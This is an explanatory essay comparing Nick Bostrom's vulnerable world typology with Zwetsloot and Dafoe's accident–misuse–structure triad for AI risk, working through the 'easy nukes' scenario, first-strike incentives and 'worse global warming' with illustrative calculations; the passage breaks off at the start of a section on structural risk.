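# The Vulnerable World Typology and the Accident–Misuse–Structure Triad: Two Classifications of Technological Risk Compared

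## The two classifications and the questions they were made to answer

The vulnerable world typology and the accident–misuse–structure triad are two ways of sorting the dangers of technology. The first, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers inventions of any kind that could devastate civilization. The second, by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, covers harms of any size from artificial intelligence (AI). Both appeared in 2019 and came out of the same institute at Oxford University.

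The two lists seem to line up, though neither text draws the parallels. Bostrom's category for destruction that becomes too easy resembles misuse, his two categories for harmful incentives resemble structure, and his category for hidden hazards resembles accident. How far these parallels hold depends on what the categories mean in each text.

### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

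The words "that invents it" exclude some familiar catastrophes. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies, but those societies had not invented them, though Bostrom grants that one could call this a black-ball event for those peoples. He also uses "technology" broadly, so an ideology or a way of organizing institutions could in principle be a black ball.

Bostrom uses nuclear history to argue that humanity has been lucky. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made with an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He argues that governments could not have kept the method secret for long and that many cities would have been destroyed.

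Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected to this argument in a conversation with Bostrom on the TED stage in April 2019 (*How civilization could destroy itself*, Amara's transcript). He said that if nuclear reactions were that easy to set off, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom answered that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance. His reply shows that the history of life does not rule out black balls that are easy to make, but it gives no reason to think that the urn holds any.

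Bostrom himself points out weaknesses in the metaphor. In a plain urn, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so nobody could sensibly choose to draw some balls later than others. He therefore suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Strings tie some balls together, and the urn is a long tube because certain inventions must come before others. Anderson also complained that the metaphor makes the future look predetermined. Bostrom defended only a weak determinism, in which people who keep inventing will eventually pull out all the balls but can choose what to do with them.

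Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He does not give a date or say how probable "extremely likely" is. A long run of safe inventions could not refute the hypothesis, since the dangerous capabilities might still lie ahead. Nor does the hypothesis imply that devastation is inevitable, because civilization could sufficiently leave the default condition, which Bostrom calls stabilization.

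### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom identifies three features of this condition, which is also the present state of the world. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to virtually rule out illegal acts by small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states see vital security interests at stake. The third is diversity of motive. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

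Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Civilization can survive that failure while individuals have little destructive power, but it might not if they had much more.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Their possible motives, he says, include hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and plain curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He cites no data for the figure. His closest evidence is the behaviour of malicious hackers, some of whom have crippled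 city services for ransom, and he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack. An extortionist who expects to get away with the money is also a doubtful example, because he does not expect to suffer for what he does. Still, the argument depends only on the number not being zero or close to zero, which is much easier to accept than any particular estimate.

### How bad is devastation?

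Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which cut world GDP by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered a few years later.

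This is an enormous catastrophe, but it is well short of extinction. Bostrom also defines a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), in which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. He means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanent damage to its future potential. He works with the lower threshold because he is asking whether the dangers of the present order could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or world government. That question can arise even when extinction is not at stake, since someone who distrusts surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. As Bostrom told Anderson, the estimated probability depends on the threshold chosen.

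Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that the paper's concepts help people think about humanity's overall situation. The typology can therefore be useful even to a reader who doubts that any black ball exists.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom names each type after an imagined scenario:

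- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to use that ability.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
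- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter): a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated actors would go ahead and cause devastation by bad luck.

Shorter accounts of the typology often leave out one of the four types, usually Type-0. The abstract of Bostrom's paper gives three examples (amateur biohacking, an arms race that rewards whoever strikes first, and a profitable process with disastrous side effects), which match Types 1, 2a and 2b. The paper's conclusion covers the same three types, and at TED Bostrom spoke of "these three types of vulnerability". *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe from 2021, also describes those three, but presents them as some among several possible kinds. FBK Magazine's *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023) keeps all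 four.

Bostrom gives no reason for the omission, but a likely one is that his remedies suit Type-0 poorly. His definitions of the other three types all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, which better policing or global governance would change. The definition of Type-0 does not mention that condition, since people who cooperate perfectly can still be wrong about the physics. The omission matters for a comparison with the triad because a reader who knows only the short version would conclude that Bostrom's typology has no place for accidents.

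### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that, by early 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a technology unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious intent, such as deepfakes made for political disruption. Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads the road.

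Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division useful but too narrow, because it directs attention to the last cause before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that cause too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. This was urgent because governments had already adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that these would tackle too few problems with too few tools.

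Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first treated the crash as a technical accident and blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but argue that career and market pressures also raised the risk.

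They therefore added a third perspective, structural risk. In the sense that follows from their essay, this is risk that arises because technology shapes, or is shaped by, the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. For instance, if AI made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, even competent and well-meaning leaders might feel driven to dangerous choices. Existing competition might also push people to build or use AI carelessly, as at Uber.

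Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system in 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof that the railways were one.

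Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish the perspectives by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Analysts of misuse look for a malicious individual whose motives or access could change, and analysts of accidents look for an engineer who could be more careful. In both cases, that change could substantially reduce the risk. From a structural perspective, changing one person's behavior would often leave the risk about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

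Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly treat structure as a perspective that should complement the accident and misuse perspectives, although the word "triad" and their essay's subtitle, *Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, suggest three separate categories. They say that structures can cause harms that at first look like plain accidents or misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident at its last step but had earlier structural causes, and the scheme allows both descriptions.

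### A shared origin and different purposes

Bostrom's ideas were circulating before Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* page lists a post about Bostrom's "new paper" dated 9 November 2018, and a Chinese translation on his website, *弱势世界假设* (2018), is labelled a working paper. The finished version appeared in the November 2019 issue of the journal *Global Policy*.

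Bostrom, Dafoe and Zwetsloot were also close colleagues. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then included the Center for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe was director and Zwetsloot was a research affiliate. Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments, and the acknowledgments in both texts include Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn and Ben Garfinkel. These ties make it likely that each side knew of the other's thinking, but they are not evidence that either scheme derives from the other. Bostrom's reference list does not include the Lawfare essay, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss his typology.

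Bostrom wanted to know which inventions a civilization could survive if its policing and coordination stayed roughly as poor as ours are now, so he needs a threshold of harm and counts any technology that might cross it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to show AI policymakers where to look for the causes of harm, and a threshold would hinder that. One death in a road crash is enough to make their point, and they count monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy among the possible structural effects of AI. None of these comes near Bostrom's threshold. Conversely, a physics experiment that destroyed the planet would clearly be a vulnerability in his scheme but would fall outside an essay about AI, even though one could naturally call it an accident.

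## Easy destruction compared with misuse

Misuse is the act of deliberately using a technology to do harm, while a Type-1 vulnerability is a state of the world in which enough people could commit such acts to bring civilization down. Because both involve deliberate harm, they look like the safest match between the two schemes, but they cover different cases, and an argument against one often does not apply to the other.

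### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's full definition of Type-1 requires that the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely given the semi-anarchic default condition. Whether an invention qualifies therefore depends on how much harm one use does, how hard it is to use, how many people want to use it, and how well states can stop them. The same invention could qualify in some worlds and not others. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen similarly observes that fire is much less of a danger where people have fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and suitable laws.

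Most of the "easy nukes" story, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, metal and glass, is about why the obvious countermeasures fail. Szilard wants his fellow physicists to stop publishing, but he cannot tell them why without spreading the secret, and they have little reason to listen without an explanation. Suppose he wins over Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away, so dismissed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess right, and some of those tell their friends. Spies carry the method abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway. Bostrom's general point is that as more people become able to release a secret on their own, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty.

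Governments could then try to remove the ingredients, but no civilization can do without metal. If they banned glass, broken pieces would still be around for a long time. Some people would also hide their batteries before the police could seize them. In the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors abandon others and give up electricity and glass, and the authorities punish possession of forbidden materials harshly, even with execution on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another. Even then, the danger would return once people relearned how to make sheet glass and generators. This kind of vulnerability ends only if protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the weapon.

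The account of how the secret leaks is convincing because it relies only on ordinary curiosity and vanity. But for the cities to be ruined, a large number of people would also have to use the bomb once they had it.

### Ease, destructiveness and the number of attackers

Bostrom varies the scenario to show how easy destruction must be to count as a vulnerability. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which he considers a clear vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite qualify because, although well-resourced terrorist groups would become more dangerous, most cities would probably survive.

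"Moderately easy bio-doom" keeps the five people, their modest skills and their year of work, but they now produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Here Bostrom's verdict is the opposite, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Nothing about the attackers has changed. A Type-1 vulnerability exists, he concludes, if it is either extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. ("Moderate" here can mean the loss of a city.)

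When destruction is easy, devastation may still take hundreds of attackers, but they don't have to know each other or agree. Each destroys one city for their own reasons. Bostrom thinks this would happen more or less by the law of large numbers, provided that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it. He adds that the idea would be on everyone's mind after the first attack.

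He does not work out the totals, but his figures make it possible to do so. One person in a million is again 8,000 people, and the threshold of 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. If each successful attack kills a million people, devastation takes 1,200 successes, so 15 per cent of the 8,000 would have to succeed. The required share falls quickly as attacks become more destructive:

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Share of 8,000 attackers who must succeed |
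|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 15% |
| 10 million | 120 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | 0.15% |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |

If each of the 8,000 attackers in the bottom row has a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, the average number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^8,000, or about 63 per cent. Few people would call that "extremely likely". Tripling each attacker's chance to 3 in 8,000 raises the chance of at least one success to about 95 per cent.

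The top row has a much sharper boundary. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 14 per cent gives less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching 1,200 successes, and a rate of 16 per cent gives more than a 99 per cent chance. Real attempts would not be independent. Early attacks would attract imitators, as Bostrom expects, but they would also lead to more policing and drive people out of the cities, so later attacks would kill fewer people. But a long fall in world GDP of more than half also counts as devastation, and a world that had given up electricity would surely reach that threshold well before 1.2 billion people had died.

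The same arithmetic supports Bostrom's opposite verdicts on the two "moderately easy" cases. The 8,000 people would form 1,600 teams of five. If a device of a few kilotons killed 100,000 people, which is a high estimate, then even if every team succeeded once, 160 million people would die, or 2 per cent of the world's population. If each team instead had a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding with the biological agent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 96 per cent.

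These totals leave out time, which Sotos (2017) includes in a simple model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. In the model, E is the number of actors who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that a given one of them will use it in any year. The chance that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median remaining life is roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos counts only actors who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons he therefore puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are fairly well known.

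*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to engineered plagues. About 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If creating such a plague also required so much money that only 2,755 actors could do it, the median would be 251 years.

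The short estimate uses a broad definition of who is capable, since Sotos was imagining a technique that nobody has yet described. It also treats one in a million as a chance that applies to each scientist anew every year. If it is instead a fixed share of people, as in Bostrom's residual, the chance that any of the 180,000 scientists belongs to it is only about one in six. Sotos's P includes ineptitude and unsafe design as well as hatred, so his model counts some accidents as well as attacks.

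### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would lower the danger surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might plausibly cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. It might let an average person kill a million people, or just as easily ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of willing people needed for devastation is therefore uncertain over several orders of magnitude, and Bostrom treats each as about equally likely.

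Bostrom does not spell out the derivation. It assumes that the number of people needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering k orders of magnitude. Halving the size of the residual from R to R/2 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between those two values. On a logarithmic scale that interval has a length of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, wherever it falls. The probability of devastation therefore drops by 0.30/k, provided that R/2 and R both lie within the range. For k = 3 the drop is 10 percentage points, and for k = 6 it is 5. Bostrom's example, from a million deaths per person up to everyone alive, covers about four orders of magnitude and gives 7.5 points.

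These are absolute drops in probability, whereas Bostrom refers to a percentage of the risk. The two agree only if devastation was nearly certain beforehand. The proportional cut is 0.30 divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the smallest number of people that could suffice and R. If one person could suffice and R is 8,000, the difference is 3.9 orders of magnitude and the cut is about 7.7 per cent, well within Bostrom's range. If R is at least twice as large as any number that could be needed, halving it does not reduce the risk.

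This result concerns an unknown invention and can mislead when applied to a particular one. If one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe, and 8,000 attackers would on average produce one, halving their number lowers the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 39 per cent. In Sotos's model, halving the number of capable actors doubles civilization's median survival time, though civilization still ends eventually. Reducing the number of attackers would help a good deal where attacks are hard and rarely succeed. Bostrom's pessimism is better suited to inventions so easy to use or so destructive that a few thousand willing people are far more than enough.

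### What counts as misuse

The idea of misuse involves no such counting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it as unethical use, and their examples range from phishing to small drones that could serve as mobile bombs. Later definitions put more weight on intention. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. The definition in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, is narrower still and covers AI systems that people use for "some malicious purpose".

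The differences matter in borderline cases. A company might collect private photographs to train a face-recognition system and make money from it. Many people would call this unethical, but the company wants profit and may have no intent to harm, let alone malice, so it clearly commits misuse only under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording. Negligence is hard to classify for a similar reason. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* observed that an unintended catastrophe caused by negligence would fall somewhere between accident and misuse.

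Anderljung and Hazell admit that what counts as harmful depends on one's values and that "misuse" is a political and contested word. They try to keep to cases that most of society would condemn, such as automated fraud, propaganda, pornographic images of people who did not consent, and the Chinese government's use of face recognition and predictive policing in its persecution of the Uyghurs. Their list has no minimum severity and includes states as well as petty criminals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, divides misuse by purpose into "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", as Gizmodo reports in *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. Only misuse for destruction resembles Type-1, because someone who wants to rule the world presumably does not want to destroy it.

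Anderljung and Hazell also describe the steps of a single misuse, which they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, and the harm then reaches its victims. Society can intervene at each step or punish the culprit afterwards. The threat of prison can deter most fraudsters, but it does little to deter the apocalyptic residual, who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

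### Three test cases

A criminal who uses a deepfake of a company director's voice to steal a large sum is committing misuse on any of the definitions. The fraud is far from a Type-1 vulnerability, however large the sum, and making it easier would not turn it into one. The motive is money, which appeals to a great many people, and each fraud does little damage by Bostrom's standards. If such frauds multiplied until they wrecked the world economy, they would belong under Type-2b, where ordinary incentives lead many actors to do slight damage.

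Suppose that one person destroys a city of a million people. This is misuse, but the dead amount to about 0.0125 per cent of the world's population. Whether the attack reveals a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how many other people could do the same, which an investigator could not learn by studying only the attacker and his victims. If the attacker was one of three people who had a device that could do this, the authorities can lock up the other two devices. If he followed instructions that any student could follow, many others could repeat the attack, and civilization is in serious danger.

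The two categories also differ slightly on intention. Bostrom's residual includes people who act from delusion, or just to see what would happen. A deluded man who sets off a bomb believing it will heal the city does not intend a harmful outcome, so Anderljung and Hazell's definition seems to leave him out, although he counts towards a Type-1 vulnerability.

The triad classifies a state's unjustified attack on its neighbour with autonomous weapons as misuse. Bostrom would not put it under Type-1, which concerns individuals and small groups. If the attack could devastate civilization and the state had ordinary strategic reasons to make it, the case is Type-2a. A state fits neither type well if its ruler would destroy civilization at any cost to himself, with a weapon that only states can build. He does not respond to the incentives that define Type-2a, and the weapon is not easy to make, as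 Type-1 weapons are. One could stretch the formal definition of Type-1 to cover him, since it allows more destructive weapons to be harder to make. Bostrom does not discuss this case, but it is clearly misuse under the triad.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk is whether a change in one person's behaviour would leave it largely intact. In "easy nukes", arresting any one of the 8,000 would barely reduce the danger. By this test a Type-1 vulnerability is structural, although every attack it makes possible is misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give this reading some support. One question they would ask from a structural perspective is whether a technology produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse", and easy diffusion is what makes "easy nukes" so dangerous. They do not mention Type-1, so the conclusion is an inference from their test.

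### Is destruction getting easier, and for whom?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards anything like "easy nukes". In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking and financial crashes. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

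Hanson cited two other people in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair point about the price, but a thief would still need people who could move and operate the weapon.

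Sandberg's finding is the more useful of the two because it identifies what has kept small actors weak. Nielsen's figures for nuclear weapons support it. He puts the cost of an American B83 thermonuclear bomb at about $8,000 per kilotonne of yield in 2023 dollars, far less than he had expected. Destructive energy is therefore already cheap, and the protection comes from the scarce materials and large organization that a bomb requires. A Type-1 invention would remove the need for them.

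Hanson's objection works well against people who say that the world is steadily drifting into danger, but much less well against Bostrom, who, as Hanson acknowledges, does not claim that the actual world is vulnerable. A vulnerability could arrive suddenly. In the "easy nukes" story, a graph of the damage that small groups could do would have shown nothing unusual until the day of Szilard's idea. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons officer who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without modern physics, it does seem absurd that quickly bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

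Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would think a fire that could consume their world was impossible until they understood enough chemistry to start one. He has not done the detailed calculations. Like Bostrom in his reply to Anderson, Nielsen argues that such a recipe need not already have turned up by chance, since only a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of matter occur in nature, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search in the right place.

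These replies show that a hidden route to easy destruction is possible, but they give little indication of how likely it is. The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that no set of capabilities is at all likely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument. But those who believe in a hidden recipe have no direct evidence either, and the flat record that Hanson and Sandberg describe should lower our estimate of the chance that a Type-1 vulnerability is close. Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely scenarios produces bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". The misuse category does not depend on this dispute, because it includes fraud and propaganda, which do harm now whatever the trend in killing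 power.

Another objection is that most people who want to kill on a huge scale lack the competence, and most people with the competence have better options. Amodei makes this point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Harman quotes in *The Dispossessed Capable*, he describes the kind of person who could release a plague as probably a highly educated biologist with a disciplined personality, a promising career and "a lot to lose".

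The same essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated, which complicates this portrait. The two observations could both be true. If attacks take skill, the attackers the world hears about will be more skilled than the people who only wish they could attack. A good general education is also far from enough to enable someone to destroy a city.

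Suppose the objection is right and skilled people are ten times less likely than others to belong to the residual. Among the 180,000 scientists in the earlier example, the chance of finding even one willing person drops from about one in six to under 2 per cent. That protection is valuable, but it depends on the technology staying difficult to use. Once anyone can use it, all 8,000 willing people are capable, even if few of them are biologists. Amodei himself fears that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive".

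The objection gives good reason to think that the world has not reached a Type-1 vulnerability, but it does not rule out a future invention creating one. It is strongest against Bostrom's "moderately easy" scenarios. Five people who want to end civilization would have to find one another and work together for a year without quarreling or attracting an informer, which disturbed or impulsive people would probably find hard. Organized groups can manage it more easily, and Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The figure of 8,000 willing people is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious attempts at anything that requires a team, but a much better guide for the kitchen-sink version, where each person could act alone in an afternoon.

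## Harmful incentives compared with structural risk

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on people with very unusual motives, since few would destroy a city if they would suffer greatly for it. In Type-2a and Type-2b, the people who do the damage can have ordinary motives, such as safety, money or convenience, but their circumstances give them incentives to do something destructive. Structural risk is similar in that incentives push even competent and well-meaning people towards harm. It matches Type-2b well but Type-2a less closely, because Type-2a includes deliberate attacks that could just as well count as misuse. Structural risk also covers many harms that Bostrom's threshold excludes.

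### "Safe first strike"

Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can produce "civilization-devastating harms" and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to do so. His illustration starts from real nuclear deterrence. A state has a secure second strike if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines helped provide this ability, because strategists widely believed that no attacker could destroy them all in a first strike.

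Bostrom then imagines that submarines were easy to track, and that nuclear weapons were so fragile that one explosion would destroy others over a much wider area. Missile launches would also be very hard to detect, so a state could not fire back before the missiles landed. The side that struck first would survive fairly well, or might at least believe that it would, and the other would be utterly destroyed. Bostrom thinks that mutual fear could then easily trigger "a dash to all-out war". These changes increase the reward for attacking first, but they do not make destruction easier in the Type-1 sense, because only large, advanced states can build the weapons.

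In a second version, an aggressor profits from attacking. In the real world, a nuclear first strike is attractive mainly because it removes the fear of suffering one. But conquest could bring large economic gains if a new manufacturing or energy technology made physical resources more valuable, or if population growth made farmland vital again. Bostrom notes that some scholars of international relations attribute much of the recent peace to the falling value of conquest, though others disagree.

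Bostrom gives no figures for either version, but a simple calculation, which is not his, shows how technology could lead a state to start a war out of fear. Let a be the state's loss if it strikes first, b its loss if it is struck, and p the probability it assigns to an attack by its rival. Striking first brings a certain loss of a, while waiting brings an expected loss of p × b, since the state loses nothing if no attack comes. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss once p exceeds a/b.

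Suppose b, the loss from being attacked, is 100. If the rival has submarines that would survive a first strike and retaliate, a government that struck first might lose 90. If it wanted only to minimize its losses, it would strike only if it thought the rival more than 90 per cent likely to attack. If new technology reduces the loss from striking first to 10, it would strike if it thought the likelihood was above 10 per cent.

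Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose each government sees a 5 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor who will attack regardless. With a at 10, that is too low to justify a strike. But a peaceful rival might also attack out of fear. If a government puts the chance of that at 6 per cent, the total chance of attack is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06, or about 10.7 per cent, and striking now is justified. The rival can make the same calculation. With a at 90, the same suspicions would leave both sides far below the level that would justify an attack.

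If conquest is profitable enough, a falls below zero, and striking pays even for a government that is sure its rival will never attack. Reassurance could therefore prevent a war only in the first version. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the second version, even neighbours who trusted each other that much would have to give up a profit to keep the peace.

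The calculation leaves out moral restraint and everything a government could do short of attacking. It also relies on leaders' estimates of their losses, which may be badly wrong. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Nuclear winter could make a first strike ruinous for the attacker even without retaliation, but it does not deter planners who ignore it.

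Bostrom's definition of Type-2a does not say how strong the incentive must be. A weak incentive that leaders nearly always resist would seem to fit the definition, even though the vulnerable world hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely.

### "Worse global warming"

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors face incentives to take "some slightly damaging action", as Bostrom puts it, and the combined effect devastates civilization, even if no single actor could do so alone. He cites typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant action to reduce emissions, and he imagines how the problem could have been far worse. The climate might have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced 15 or 20°C of warming. Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and clean energy harder to develop. Or greenhouse gases might have built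 up for years with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly shot up. He adds that warming might threaten civilization itself only if geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, were also infeasible.

Bostrom concedes that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate, since carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period than now. He therefore suggests a less remote example involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and are also very potent greenhouse gases. In this example, industry finds CFCs useful on a far greater scale, and their effect on the climate is severe but delayed. This version is more convincing because CFCs do not occur in nature in significant quantities, so the long survival of life on Earth is little evidence of how much of them the planet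 could tolerate.

To estimate how large the incentive would have to be, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, and that devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. If X is zero, few people would bother. He guesses that the value that would tempt half the population is small, "perhaps less than 1 per cent", which is less than $200 for someone who earns $20,000 a year.

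Even those who took the action would lose far more than they gained. Suppose devastation halves world GDP, and the people who take the action earn half of the world's income. If X is 1 per cent, they gain 0.5 per cent of world GDP a year, and the world loses a hundred times as much. Each of them gains 1 per cent of their income and loses about half of it. But a person who refuses also loses about half if enough others go ahead.

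Bostrom bases the 1 per cent guess on how little most people give to global charity. He admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which weakens the comparison because his example is about causing harm. On the other hand, a donor can expect the money to help somebody, while a person who refuses to take the damaging action can be almost certain that refusing will not save civilization. The guess is plausible, but the charity figures are weak evidence for it.

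Bostrom also does not expect much from making people more altruistic. If tempting half the population to act harmfully took a gain of 2 per cent of income instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only where the private gain was between 1 and 2 per cent. He makes the same kind of argument about halving the apocalyptic residual.

For Bostrom, Type-2a and Type-2b both involve incentives that would move a wide range of normally motivated actors. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars did so. Similarly, it would not be very alarming that a handful of actors could launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million of those with the ability would choose to. He counts nine nuclear-armed states, and at those odds the chance that at least one would launch a first strike is about 1 in 111,000. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the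 same odds are deadly because billions of people have the ability.

### Structure as effect and as cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's analysis of structure covers both how a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects what people do with the technology.

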